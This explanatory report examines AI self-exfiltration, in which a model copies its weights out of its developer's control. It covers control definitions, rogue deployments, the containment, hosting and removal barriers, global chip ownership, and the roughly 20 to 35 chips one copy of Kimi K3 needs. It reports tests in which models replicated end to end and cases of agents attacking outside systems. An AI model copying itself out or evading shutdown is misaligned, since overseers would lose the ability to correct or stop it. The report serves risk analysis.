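# Compute concentration and how long AI self-exfiltration can be prevented

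## What self-exfiltration is and when it stops being preventable

AI self-exfiltration occurs when an AI model copies its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, to computers its developer does not control. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, so a model that had copied itself out could keep operating after its developer switched off the original. Researchers have seen limited versions of self-exfiltration in laboratory tests. The hardware is scarce because large models run on specialised chips, and a few companies own most of the world's supply. This may leave an escaped model with nowhere to run, but it is unclear for how long.

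### Weights and the chips that run them

A general-purpose AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units with connections of varying strength between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and large models have billions or trillions of weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, explains that during training the model makes mistakes on a very large number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the mistakes smaller. After training, the weights are stored in files that aren't tied to the building where the training took place.

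Running a trained model to produce output (inference) means passing an input through layers that each multiply what they receive by their own weights. A chatbot repeats this for every word or piece of a word, so one paragraph of output can take trillions of multiplications. An ordinary processor does these slowly. Graphics processing units (GPUs) do thousands at once and keep the weights in fast memory close to the circuits that do the multiplying. The largest models don't fit in one chip's memory, so their weights have to be split across several chips that exchange results quickly.

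Training an AI model takes far more computing power than running it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the first stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. An escaped model would already have its trained weights, so it would need only enough hardware to run, which is a small fraction of what was used to train it. People can easily overlook this when they argue from the scarcity of chips.

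Copying is also very hard to undo, because each copy works as well as the original and can itself be copied. A stored copy does nothing until a person or program loads it onto suitable chips, which also means that it gives no sign that it exists. Some developers already publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall such an open-weight model after release.

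### Leike's rule of thumb

*Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* (2023), by Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, defines control of a model as the ability to take it down, restrict access to it, move it to another server or delete it. For the near future, Leike suggested simply asking "is the model running on your servers". If it is, the developer can stop it on noticing a problem and limit further harm, though some will already have happened. If the model runs on someone else's server, the developer has to ask the owner, who may be slow or unwilling to help, or may never reply.

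The shortcut is less precise than the definition in two ways. First, developers rent much of their computing, so "your servers" often means machines that belong to a partner, and control then depends on whether the developer can get them switched off at once. Second, a model can run on the developer's own machines while doing things the developer doesn't know about. That model is still under control in Leike's sense because the developer could stop it, even though nobody is exercising that control.

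Leike distinguished the ability to self-exfiltrate from the tendency to do it. A model with the ability might never try. But once a model has the ability, safety depends on its alignment (whether its behaviour matches what its developer intends), and Leike put the burden of proof on the developer. Leike also saw a drawback to tighter security. It makes escape harder, so the models that do escape will be more capable and more harmful.

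Leike thought an escaped model would probably fall behind, because improving itself would take a lot of GPUs and world-class skill in machine learning, while its former developer would keep training better models. It might only try to earn enough to pay its own computing bills, perhaps through crime. This is more reassuring about the model's relative influence than about the absolute harm it could do. A model that can break into hospitals' computers keeps that skill when a better model comes out, although the hospitals may by then have better defences.

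### Four events that people confuse

Journalists tend to call several different things "AI escape". These differ in who acts and where the weights end up, but the most useful distinction is who can turn the model off.

| Event | Who or what acts | Where the model runs | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Hackers, spies or employees | Hardware the thieves own or rent | The thieves, or whoever owns the hardware |
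| Self-exfiltration | The model | Computers outside the developer's control | The owners of those computers |
| Agents acting on outside systems | The model, through a network connection | The developer's servers, as before | The developer |
| Rogue deployment inside the data center | The model, an employee or a hacker | The developer's servers, without permission | The developer, once it notices |

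Theft and self-exfiltration both put a model's weights outside its developer's control. They can overlap, because a person could instruct a model to copy itself out, which Leike counted as self-exfiltration through misuse. The difference matters once the weights are out, because thieves have their own reasons to control the stolen model and guard it from other thieves.

The third row covers what has made headlines. AI agents are models that take actions through software tools, and they can damage distant systems without moving their weights. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes breaking in (getting into somebody else's system) from breaking out (getting past the limits of one's own), and counts both as having already happened. Sourbut's running example is the July 2026 case in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models,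 which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in the newsletter *AISN #78*. As of October 2026, Sourbut still considered full escape hypothetical.

A rogue deployment is a set of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, which introduced the term in 2024, used it for any running copy that lacks the developer's safety measures, including stolen and self-exfiltrated copies. The post's main argument was that unless a model is wildly superhuman, it needs a great many actions to cause a catastrophe and risks discovery at each one while monitored, but it needs only a few to start an unmonitored copy. Once that copy is running, the large number of actions no longer offers protection, because they aren't monitored.

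Redwood Research thought that a copy that stays inside the data center might be a bigger problem than one that leaves, because simple measures such as a cap on uploads could make it easy to catch weights on their way out. But the developer knows where the data center is and can, at great expense, shut the whole thing down.

### Why the number of hosts matters more than the first copy

If a model copies its weights to another company's server, the developer has lost control in Leike's sense, but the situation is still recoverable because that company can stop the copy if it cooperates. One company's cooperation is no longer enough when copies run on several hosts with unrelated owners, which we call outside redundancy.

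One surviving copy may be enough for the AI to start over, and the chance of shutting down every copy falls quickly as the number of hosts grows. As a toy calculation, suppose each owner, when asked, has a 95% chance of shutting down its copy in time, and that owners act independently. With 20 hosts, the chance that every owner succeeds is 0.95^20, or about 36%. With 100 hosts, it is about 0.6%.

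Real hosts aren't independent. A single court order might cover thirty of them, and the uncooperative ones might all be in places where no such order can be enforced. But counting owners, as the calculation does, is still correct. Fifty copies in fifty accounts at one cloud company count as one host, because the company can close all fifty accounts. This is the main reason to think that concentrating chips among few owners might help.

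Outside redundancy is also roughly when the situation starts to fit expert definitions of loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for general-purpose AI that operates "outside of anyone's control" where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". One copy with one cooperative host doesn't meet this definition, but copies with a hundred unrelated hosts plausibly do, because regaining control would be "extremely costly". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole emergency response scheme on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible". The distinction matters here too, because a world willing to do almost anything to remove the copies might still succeed.

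Other definitions set the threshold differently. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a safety-engineering paper, quotes the international report's older wording, "no clear path to regaining control", which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still uses. It also quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, which describes the risk as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". By the code's standard, a single copy whose owner doesn't respond when contacted already counts as a loss of control.

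### Three barriers

Lasting outside redundancy requires several things to go wrong. Prevention holds while at least one of these barriers holds:

1. Containment: the weights cannot leave the developer's systems unnoticed.
2. Hosting: no suitable host would run a copy for long.
3. Removal: people take copies down faster than new ones start.

The bad outcome happens only if containment, the barriers to hosting, and removal all fail. If containment fails but the barriers to hosting hold, stray copies of the model's files exist but nothing runs them. If both fail but removal works, copies run and spread for a while, then dwindle.

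Concentration might help containment because it leaves fewer places to guard. A developer that keeps its weights in a handful of large data centers can watch the traffic leaving each one, and the weights are a large enough file to be conspicuous. But a developer that rents from the big chip owners has to trust their staff and security as well as its own. Concentration also puts an enormous amount of computing within reach of any rogue deployment inside a data center. Redwood Research estimates that such a deployment might command anywhere from a small fraction of one authorised job's compute to most of a data center's.

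The most direct argument that concentration helps prevent self-exfiltration is about hosting. If a few companies own nearly all suitable chips and check who their customers are, an escaped model has few places to run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent cloud computing. Its evidence stops before December 2025, however, and the argument already had a weakness by then, since the big owners rent their chips to strangers and don't necessarily decide what runs on them. Even a small share of the world's chips in other hands may be enough if one copy needs little computing power, and a copy that needs no data center avoids the identity checks altogether. Anthropic warned in October 2026 that models could soon replicate without data centers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without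 Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), a Reuters story. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, and stronger models completed replication from end to end. The tests were simplified, and Anthropic had removed some of the security steps, so they are better evidence of the models' skill than of how well real hosts would resist them.

Like an epidemic, escaped copies of an AI die out only if they are removed faster than they spread. If an average copy starts 0.8 new copies before somebody removes it, ten copies lead to eight, then to about six, and eventually to none. At 1.2, ten copies lead to twelve, then to about fourteen, and the number keeps growing until the copies run short of hosts. Concentration of compute helps with removal because a few hundred large sites are easier to find and list than a million small ones. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*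 (2025) points out that authorities must know where AI chips are before they can inspect them or shut them down, and suggests tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors. But the copies hardest to remove would be on hardware that no such list covers, and even at a known site the owner may hesitate to cut off thousands of paying customers to stop one of them.

The three barriers don't fail independently. A model good enough at hacking to get past containment is probably also better than average at holding on to a host and avoiding removal, so multiplying three small probabilities would underestimate the chance that all three barriers fail. However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* judged in August 2026 that the evidence so far concerned component abilities and did not show that current systems could cause full loss of control. Completing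 every step in sequence while people try to stop it is harder for a model than completing each step once in a test.

Prevention lasts for any one model until all three barriers have failed, so worldwide it ends the first time this happens to any model. Some models start with fewer than three barriers. An open-weight model has no containment from the day of its release, and anyone may host it. If such a model became able to replicate on its own, only the hosting and removal barriers could stop it, however secure other developers' data centers were.

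## Who owns and runs the world's AI chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These five American companies are the hyperscalers, the largest data center owners. The estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in the AI industry.

The 29% of AI chips that the five companies don't own still amounts to millions of chips, and the companies rent out many of the chips they do own. Both facts make it easier for a self-exfiltrated AI to find hardware to run on.

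### How the estimates work

Chip companies don't consistently publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, estimates the number by dividing chip makers' reported revenue by estimated prices. To add up different models, it compares each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic with that of Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7, for example, can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These are theoretical speeds, and real performance can differ. The count covers only dedicated AI chips from five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), which leaves out gaming graphics cards, some of which can run smaller models.

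Estimating how many chips each company owns is harder. Nvidia made roughly two thirds of the total and doesn't publish a customer list, but it has disclosed that its biggest four or five customers bring in about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI splits that half using analysts' estimates and checks the result against each company's capital spending. It estimates that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025, Meta for 13%, Amazon and Google for 9% each, and Oracle for 7% or 8%.

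Big buyers also pay less per chip. If hyperscalers make up a share *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, each dollar they spend buys (1 − *hd*)/(1 − *d*) times as many chips as it would at the average price. With *h* at one half and *d* between 5% and 10%, this raises their chip counts by 3% to 6%. Google and Amazon also design their own chips, and Epoch's researchers credit each company with the whole stock of its chips through 2025.

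Google owns the most AI computing power by a wide margin, with the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, or a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Its own TPUs account for almost 4 million of those, with a confidence interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Most of the sales estimates are less certain, with 90% intervals in which the top is about twice the bottom, and the estimates for Amazon's Trainium chips are the least certain.

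As of late November 2026, the published ownership figures end with the last quarter of 2025, so nobody outside the industry has a good number for today. Later evidence is mixed. Nvidia reported that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter ending January 2026, which would lower the five hyperscalers' share. Growth in Google's TPU supply would raise it. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Not all of those shipments go to Google, though, because Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs to own outright.

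### What the other 29% amounts to

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The 29% outside the five hyperscalers is therefore about 5.8 million.

Not all of these chips were running. After a sale, somebody has to assemble, ship and install the servers and connect the power. If that takes three months, about 16 million chips were operating at the end of 2025, the number sold by the end of September. If it takes six months, the figure is about 12 million. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of that year that it took place "within weeks". This favours the higher figure, although server makers can hold chips for a while before a company like CoreWeave receives them. If everyone installs chips equally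 fast, between 3.5 and 4.6 million of the 5.8 million were in operation.

The table divides up the 5.8 million using Epoch's estimates for the named owners. The last row is what is left after subtracting them.

| Owner | H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Chinese companies (legal purchases and Chinese-made chips) | just over 1 million |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million |
| Holders of chips smuggled into China | 0.66 million (0.29 to 1.6 million) |
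| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 0.55 million |
| Tesla | 0.12 million (September 2025) |
| Everyone else | about 2.5 million |

The last row can be roughly checked against Nvidia's sales. Epoch AI attributes about a quarter of all Nvidia computing power to owners it can't name individually. Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents, so a quarter is about 3.3 million. Subtracting Tesla's chips and the smuggled ones leaves 2.5 million, which matches the row. The two calculations share most of their inputs, so the match shows little more than that the arithmetic is consistent. Errors also change the remainder by a larger percentage than they change the total. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from its "Other" category, which had added about a million H100-equivalents. That is 5% of the world total but about a sixth of everything outside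 the five.

"Everyone else" is probably mostly neoclouds, newer and smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. There are at least dozens of them, including Nebius, Nscale and Lambda. CoreWeave is by far the largest, and has cited an outside estimate that it was larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined.

Governments own fewer AI chips than the term "sovereign AI" suggests. Nvidia uses this marketing term for projects that governments outside the United States support to build national capacity, and it attributes about 15% of its 2025 data center revenue to them. It named Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as the main sources of this revenue. But companies, many of them neoclouds, own most of these projects, so a government may support a project without controlling its chips. Public laboratories such as the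 US national laboratories own large clusters, and universities own some too. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the share of large AI computing systems owned by governments and academia had shrunk. The remaining owners are ordinary companies that bought chips to keep control of their own models or data.

CoreWeave and xAI together hold about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, but they count as only two hosts for outside redundancy, and both are American companies that a regulator can easily reach. Epoch's researchers know of no comprehensive breakdown of who owns the other 2.5 million. An average holding of 10,000 H100-equivalents would mean 250 owners, and an average of 1,000 would mean 2,500. Either number is far above five, and one copy of a model needs only a tiny fraction of what such an owner has.

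### Owning, renting, operating and housing

Epoch AI uses "ownership" informally to mean control of the chips, and credits rented chips to the cloud company that rents them out. Some of the chips have several legal owners. For instance, outside investors co-own Colossus 2, xAI's larger data center in Tennessee. Other chips serve as collateral for loans.

The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, shows that the site's owners, the chips' owner and the chips' user can all be different companies. Crusoe and Blue Owl own at least part of the site. Oracle reportedly buys all the computing hardware, and OpenAI uses it. As far as Epoch's researchers know, OpenAI owns none of the campus. Three or four companies are therefore involved with any one chip, but the chip counts as Oracle's in the 71% figure.

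Ownership is simpler at Colossus 1, also in Tennessee, where SpaceX owns the chips. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent the whole data center, which has more than 220,000 chips, along with part of Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. Google agreed to rent another 110,000 chips from SpaceX starting in October. Neither deal changed who owns the chips, but Anthropic, a competitor, now runs its models on machines that xAI built for its own models.

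Control of access to AI chips is slightly more concentrated than ownership, because Microsoft rents chips from neoclouds and rents some of them out again to its own customers. Microsoft was almost certainly the customer that accounted for 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. If it also had the use of 72% of CoreWeave's chips, counting those as Microsoft's would add about 0.6 million H100-equivalents to the hyperscalers' total and raise their share from 71% to about 74%.

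Use of the chips is much less concentrated than ownership. All the hyperscalers except Meta run large cloud businesses. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's AI computing goes to its cloud division. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Google had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, and that Google's own Gemini models used about 35% of the cloud division's half. That leaves roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents at Google alone running other companies' work. Some of that work is Anthropic's, and a great deal of it belongs to customers whose programs Google has no particular reason to examine.

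These layers make a rogue copy easier to remove but harder to detect. Each extra company between the building and the user can switch the machine off by cutting the power, closing the account or ending the lease. But each also sees less of what is happening. The landlord knows how much electricity the building draws, the chip owner knows which customer has which server, and only the customer knows what the programs are supposed to be doing. A rogue copy in a customer's account would look to the chip owner like the customer's ordinary work.

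### How much the leading developers use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimated how much computing power five of the best-resourced frontier developers were using at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (median) | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
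| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | SpaceX |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the 16 million in operation if installation takes three months. If installation is slower and only 12 million are in operation, 6.1 million would be 51%, but Google and Meta would also have fewer chips running, so the total for the five would be lower too. Epoch AI's "probably under half" is about the strongest claim the evidence supports.

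The quality of that evidence varies by developer. OpenAI has published its data center capacity (1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025), and a separate calculation from its reported cloud spending gives nearly the same answer, 1.64 million. Anthropic's number depends on an internal memo from OpenAI, a competitor. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta rest on guesses about how each parent company divides its chips between frontier AI and everything else. Epoch describes its guess about Meta as "vibe-sy" in its documentation.

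The rest of the world's AI chips have many uses. Meta and Google use large numbers of them to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Smaller developers train and run their own language models, cloud customers run open-weight ones, and others work on images, video, biology and robots. Hardware that could host an exfiltrated model is therefore already spread across thousands of commercial uses, and running an AI model on it is normal.

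### Chips whose location is poorly known

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and a black market has developed in response. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the first detailed public estimate of the smuggling. Its model gave a central estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled during 2024, with a 90% interval from 20,000 to 800,000 (CNAS, 2025). The researchers also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers' advertised stock implied about 100,000 H100s as of December 2024, though CNAS called this data patchy and likely unreliable.

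Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extended the work to the end of 2025 and estimated a cumulative 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate averages two approaches. One adds up public allegations of chips that went missing on the way to legitimate buyers and scales the total up for undiscovered cases, giving about 530,000. The other multiplies the number of sellers inside China by the volume each handles, giving about 700,000.

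Both approaches to estimating chip smuggling rely on uncertain inputs. Known allegations cover about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly 90% of that total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia could account for about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Courts haven't yet tested most of these allegations. To estimate total smuggling from them, Epoch's researchers had to assume what fraction is discovered. They used a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on analogies with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The market-based approach depends on journalists' counts of sellers, whose individual sales range from a few dozen chips a month to thousands.

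Still, independent evidence points to large-scale smuggling. China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. An estimate for the news and analysis outlet ChinaTalk put cumulative smuggling at 452,000 H100-equivalents, well within Epoch's interval.

Smuggled chips are about 3% of the world's stock, so they barely affect the global picture of concentration. They make up a larger share of the remainder, about a tenth at the central estimate and over a quarter at the upper end. Most are probably in data centers whose owners know where the chips are, and selling them isn't illegal in China. But no authority outside China has a list of them, and the buyers have good reason not to provide one.

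Legally sold chips can be hard to locate as well. Epoch AI searches for large data centers using company announcements, news reports, social media and satellite images. Its *AI data centers* reports that by September 2026 the search had identified 86 sites, which together held an estimated 44% of global AI computing power. The other 56% is probably spread over many more sites, since smaller ones attract less news coverage and are harder to recognize in satellite images. The owners know where these sites are, but no public source gives their locations.

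### The division between countries

The United States hosts about as large a share of the world's AI computing power as the five hyperscalers own. Epoch used customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* had earlier found that the United States had 75% of the computing power of the large systems in its dataset and China had 15%.

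The 28% outside the United States and the 29% outside the five hyperscalers are different sets of chips, and their similar size is a coincidence. CoreWeave's American data centers, for example, belong only to the second set, and Microsoft's European ones only to the first. Chips in both sets would be the hardest for American authorities to reach. No published estimate gives their number, but based on the end-2025 total it can't be more than about 5.6 million H100-equivalents. It is probably a good deal less, because the hyperscalers commonly build abroad.

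Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Adding the smuggled 3% gives about 8%, which is roughly in line with the customs-based estimate of 10%, given how much the methods differ. Neither figure includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which US rules generally allowed until a licensing rule restricted it in November 2026. The US Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch's data on large computing systems, says to treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and information about China's computing infrastructure is scarce.

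The largest sites are American too. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the computing capacity of the largest data center had doubled every seven months since August 2024. This growth puts more of the world's chips at single sites, where one legal order or power switch can shut them down.

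### Whether concentration will increase

OpenAI and Anthropic together used between 15% and 20% of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025, and both have been growing faster than the industry. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI offers what it calls a naïve illustration of where this leads. Start the two at 20%, let their computing power quadruple every year while the world's triples, and after *t* years their share is

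20% × (4/3)^*t*.

This gives 27% after one year, 36% after two, 47% after three, 63% after four and 84% after five. Epoch rounds the last figure to about 80%.

The result depends heavily on the gap between the two growth rates. More recent sales data suggest that the world's supply is growing more slowly than the illustration assumes. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about six times in 2023, and Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown that aren't yet statistically significant. If the world total grew 2.5 times a year and the two developers still quadrupled their computing power each year, they would have more than 80% of the total in three years, but if they slowed to tripling, they would have only about half after five years.

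The slower the chip supply grows, the harder it is for any company to keep quadrupling its compute. In May, CNAS (2026) described chip production as a binding constraint on the AI buildout, since new factories take years to build. Money might also run short. Spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, around 3% of US economic output, and in June the hyperscalers' capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter. Epoch's researchers doubt that financing will be the first constraint to stop Anthropic, which tripled its annualised revenue to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. But once the two leaders have absorbed most of the existing supply, they can't grow faster than the chip industry does. To keep quadrupling, they would then need world spending on AI compute to more than double every year, which Epoch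 thinks is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Competition may limit the leaders sooner, since Google and Meta have their own chips and ambitions, and demand for open-weight models may be surging too.

The illustration concerns who uses chips, not who owns them. Even if it came true, OpenAI and Anthropic would still rent most of theirs, largely from the same five hyperscalers, unless purchases like Anthropic's TPU order became the norm. But if two developers filled most of the world's data centers with their own work, other tenants would have a smaller share of the chips to rent and would pay more for them. Hourly GPU rental prices had already risen about 30% in 2026 by May.

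A smaller share can still be a much larger number of chips. In the illustration, the world's stock grows 243-fold in five years (3^5), while the share that the top two don't use falls from 80% to about 16%. The number of chips in that share would still grow almost 50-fold.

The five hyperscalers' share of the world's AI chips has grown since early 2024, but so has the number of chips they don't own. At the end of 2024 the world had 6.7 million H100-equivalents. Even if the hyperscalers' share was still as low then as in early 2024, at most 2.5 million of these were outside their hands. A year later the world had 20 million, and 5.8 million of them, or 29%, were outside. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times those of 2025, the world will have a little over 50 million by the end of the year, and 29% of that is about 15 million. The hyperscalers would have to own almost 90% of all AI chips to hold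 the number outside at 5.8 million.

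## How much hardware one copy of a frontier model needs

Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, fits on 20 to 35 of Nvidia's H100 chips, depending on how precisely they store its weights. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, so one copy needs one or two millionths of the world's supply. Any plausible degree of concentration would leave enough chips for a single copy. Concentration can still limit how many copies run, how fast they work and whether they could train a successor.

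### Why memory sets the minimum

To produce each token (a word or piece of a word), a chip has to read the model's weights, so the weights need to sit in fast memory. The total memory that a copy needs is

parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory.

Nearly all of a model's parameters are weights, and the number format determines how many bytes each parameter takes. Developers usually train in 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each. Rounding to one byte or half a byte loses some accuracy, though developers can reduce the loss by training the model with rounded weights. Working memory mostly holds a record of the text the model has read and written so far, so it grows with the length of each conversation and the number running at once.

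Whether a model can run at all depends less on computing speed than on memory. K3 uses about 104 billion of its parameters for each token, at roughly two operations each. An H100 can in theory do about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, enough for over 9,000 tokens, but it has only 80 gigabytes of memory, far too little for K3's weights. Some weights can be kept in slower storage, but fetching them for every token makes the model much slower, so the formula gives the minimum for running at a useful speed.

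### The figures for Kimi K3

Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists a total of 2.8 trillion parameters. K3 is a "mixture of experts", meaning that most of the network consists of 896 small sub-networks. Each token passes through only 16 of them, plus two that all tokens share, so processing a token uses fewer than 4% of the parameters.

The design saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need a different 16. All 896 have to be in fast memory for the model to respond quickly, as the Chinese technology writer 快刀青衣 (2026) explains in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*.

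At one byte per parameter, K3's weights would take up 2.8 terabytes and fill 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Moonshot AI released the weights in a format that uses four bits, or half a byte, per parameter, which would bring the total down to 1.4 terabytes. The actual files take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to the cloud company Lambda, partly because the format also stores a scaling factor for every small block of weights. They fit on 20 of the 80-gigabyte chips.

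| Format | Size of K3's weights | 80-gigabyte chips needed | Share of 20 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bytes per parameter (common in training) | 5.6 terabytes | 70 | 3.5 per million |
| One byte per parameter | 2.8 terabytes | 35 | 1.75 per million |
| As released (about half a byte) | 1.56 terabytes | 20 | 1 per million |

These counts exclude working memory, which takes less space in K3 than in older designs. In 69 of K3's 93 layers, this memory stays the same size however long the text gets. It grows with the text in only the other 24.

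Newer chips have more memory, so a copy needs fewer of them. Lambda runs one copy of K3 on 16 chips, with almost 98 gigabytes of weights on each. K3's model card lists a Dell server with Nvidia B300 chips as compatible. Such a server normally has eight chips with 288 gigabytes of memory each, or 2.3 terabytes in total, so K3's weights would fit in one server with about 0.7 terabytes to spare.

Much of the coverage of K3 gave a larger number of chips. Moonshot recommends 64 or more because, as the cloud company Hyperstack explains, K3 serves users more cheaply when many chips with fast connections share the work. 快刀青衣 estimated that 64 top-end chips would cost about 17 million yuan (over $2 million) and draw nearly 45 kilowatts, far more than a household's electricity supply. *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry* (Martindale, 2026) likewise pointed out that K3 needs substantial hardware to deploy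 at scale. Both points hold for a small business that wants its own K3, but 64 chips are only about three in every million AI chips.

The hardware needs of the best closed models are harder to estimate, because developers mostly don't disclose the models' sizes. K3 is a reasonable guide to the order of magnitude but not necessarily to the exact size. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* reports that K3 performs worse overall than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest closed models in its tests, and those may well be larger. A closed model with ten times as many parameters as K3, at one byte each, would need 350 chips, or about 18 in every million.

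### One copy and a large population

At the end of 2025, the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI chips. The other 5.8 million H100-equivalents could hold about 166,000 copies of K3, at 35 chips each. If the hyperscalers had owned 99%, the remaining 200,000 could still have held about 5,700 copies. H100-equivalents measure speed, not memory, but memory has grown roughly in proportion to speed. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as 2.3 H100s and has 2.4 times the memory of one. Most of these chips are busy with other work, so these figures are upper limits on how many copies could run.

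One copy of the weights can run many AI agents, each working on its own task, because the chips can use the weights in memory for many conversations at once. The number of agents depends on how much memory is left after the weights are loaded and how fast each agent needs to run. An AI with only the minimum hardware would have few agents, or slow ones.

The major developers can run agents on a much larger scale. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the AI hardware produced through 2027 could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models. A rogue AI with a thousandth of that hardware could run tens to hundreds of thousands of agents. That is a lot of labour for a criminal enterprise, but the owners of the other 99.9% could run about a thousand times as many agents.

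Raw chip counts understate how quickly the world's capacity to run AI agents is growing. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) reports that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Newer hardware also has better memory and faster connections between chips, which matter more for running agents than for raw speed. So a rogue AI that kept the same tiny share of the world's hardware could run more agents each year.

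But it would also face more competition for chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing about tenfold a year and supply only three- or fourfold. An AI that had to pay for computing would have to bid against every company that wanted more of it.

Training a successor would be much harder than running more agents. During training, the chips must store the weights, the adjustment to each one, running averages of past adjustments, and the intermediate results of every layer. *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an explainer on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, puts the total for K3 at tens of terabytes and says that training it would take more than a thousand GPUs.

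Training a model like K3 would be slow even with a thousand GPUs. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of text. Moonshot hasn't published how much text it used, but if it used 30 trillion tokens, training K3 took about 1.9 × 10^25 operations. A thousand H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit peak would need about 18 months to do that, and by then other developers would have moved on to better models. Adjusting an existing model takes far less computation, so a rogue AI that couldn't build a new frontier model might still be able to improve itself a little.

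### How much a small share matters

In 2024, AI safety researchers argued on an online forum about how much it would matter if rogue AIs got a small share of the world's GPUs. Even the most worried researchers thought that the world could shut rogue AIs out of most of the supply, and they didn't claim that the AIs would get as much as 5% of it.

Sceptics such as Leike in 2023 expected a rogue AI to fall behind the leading developers for lack of computing power, unless it was extremely good at replicating or improving itself or those developers slowed down a great deal. They argued that a world able to coordinate such a large slowdown could also severely restrict rogue AIs, and that these AIs would be easier to find the more work they did.

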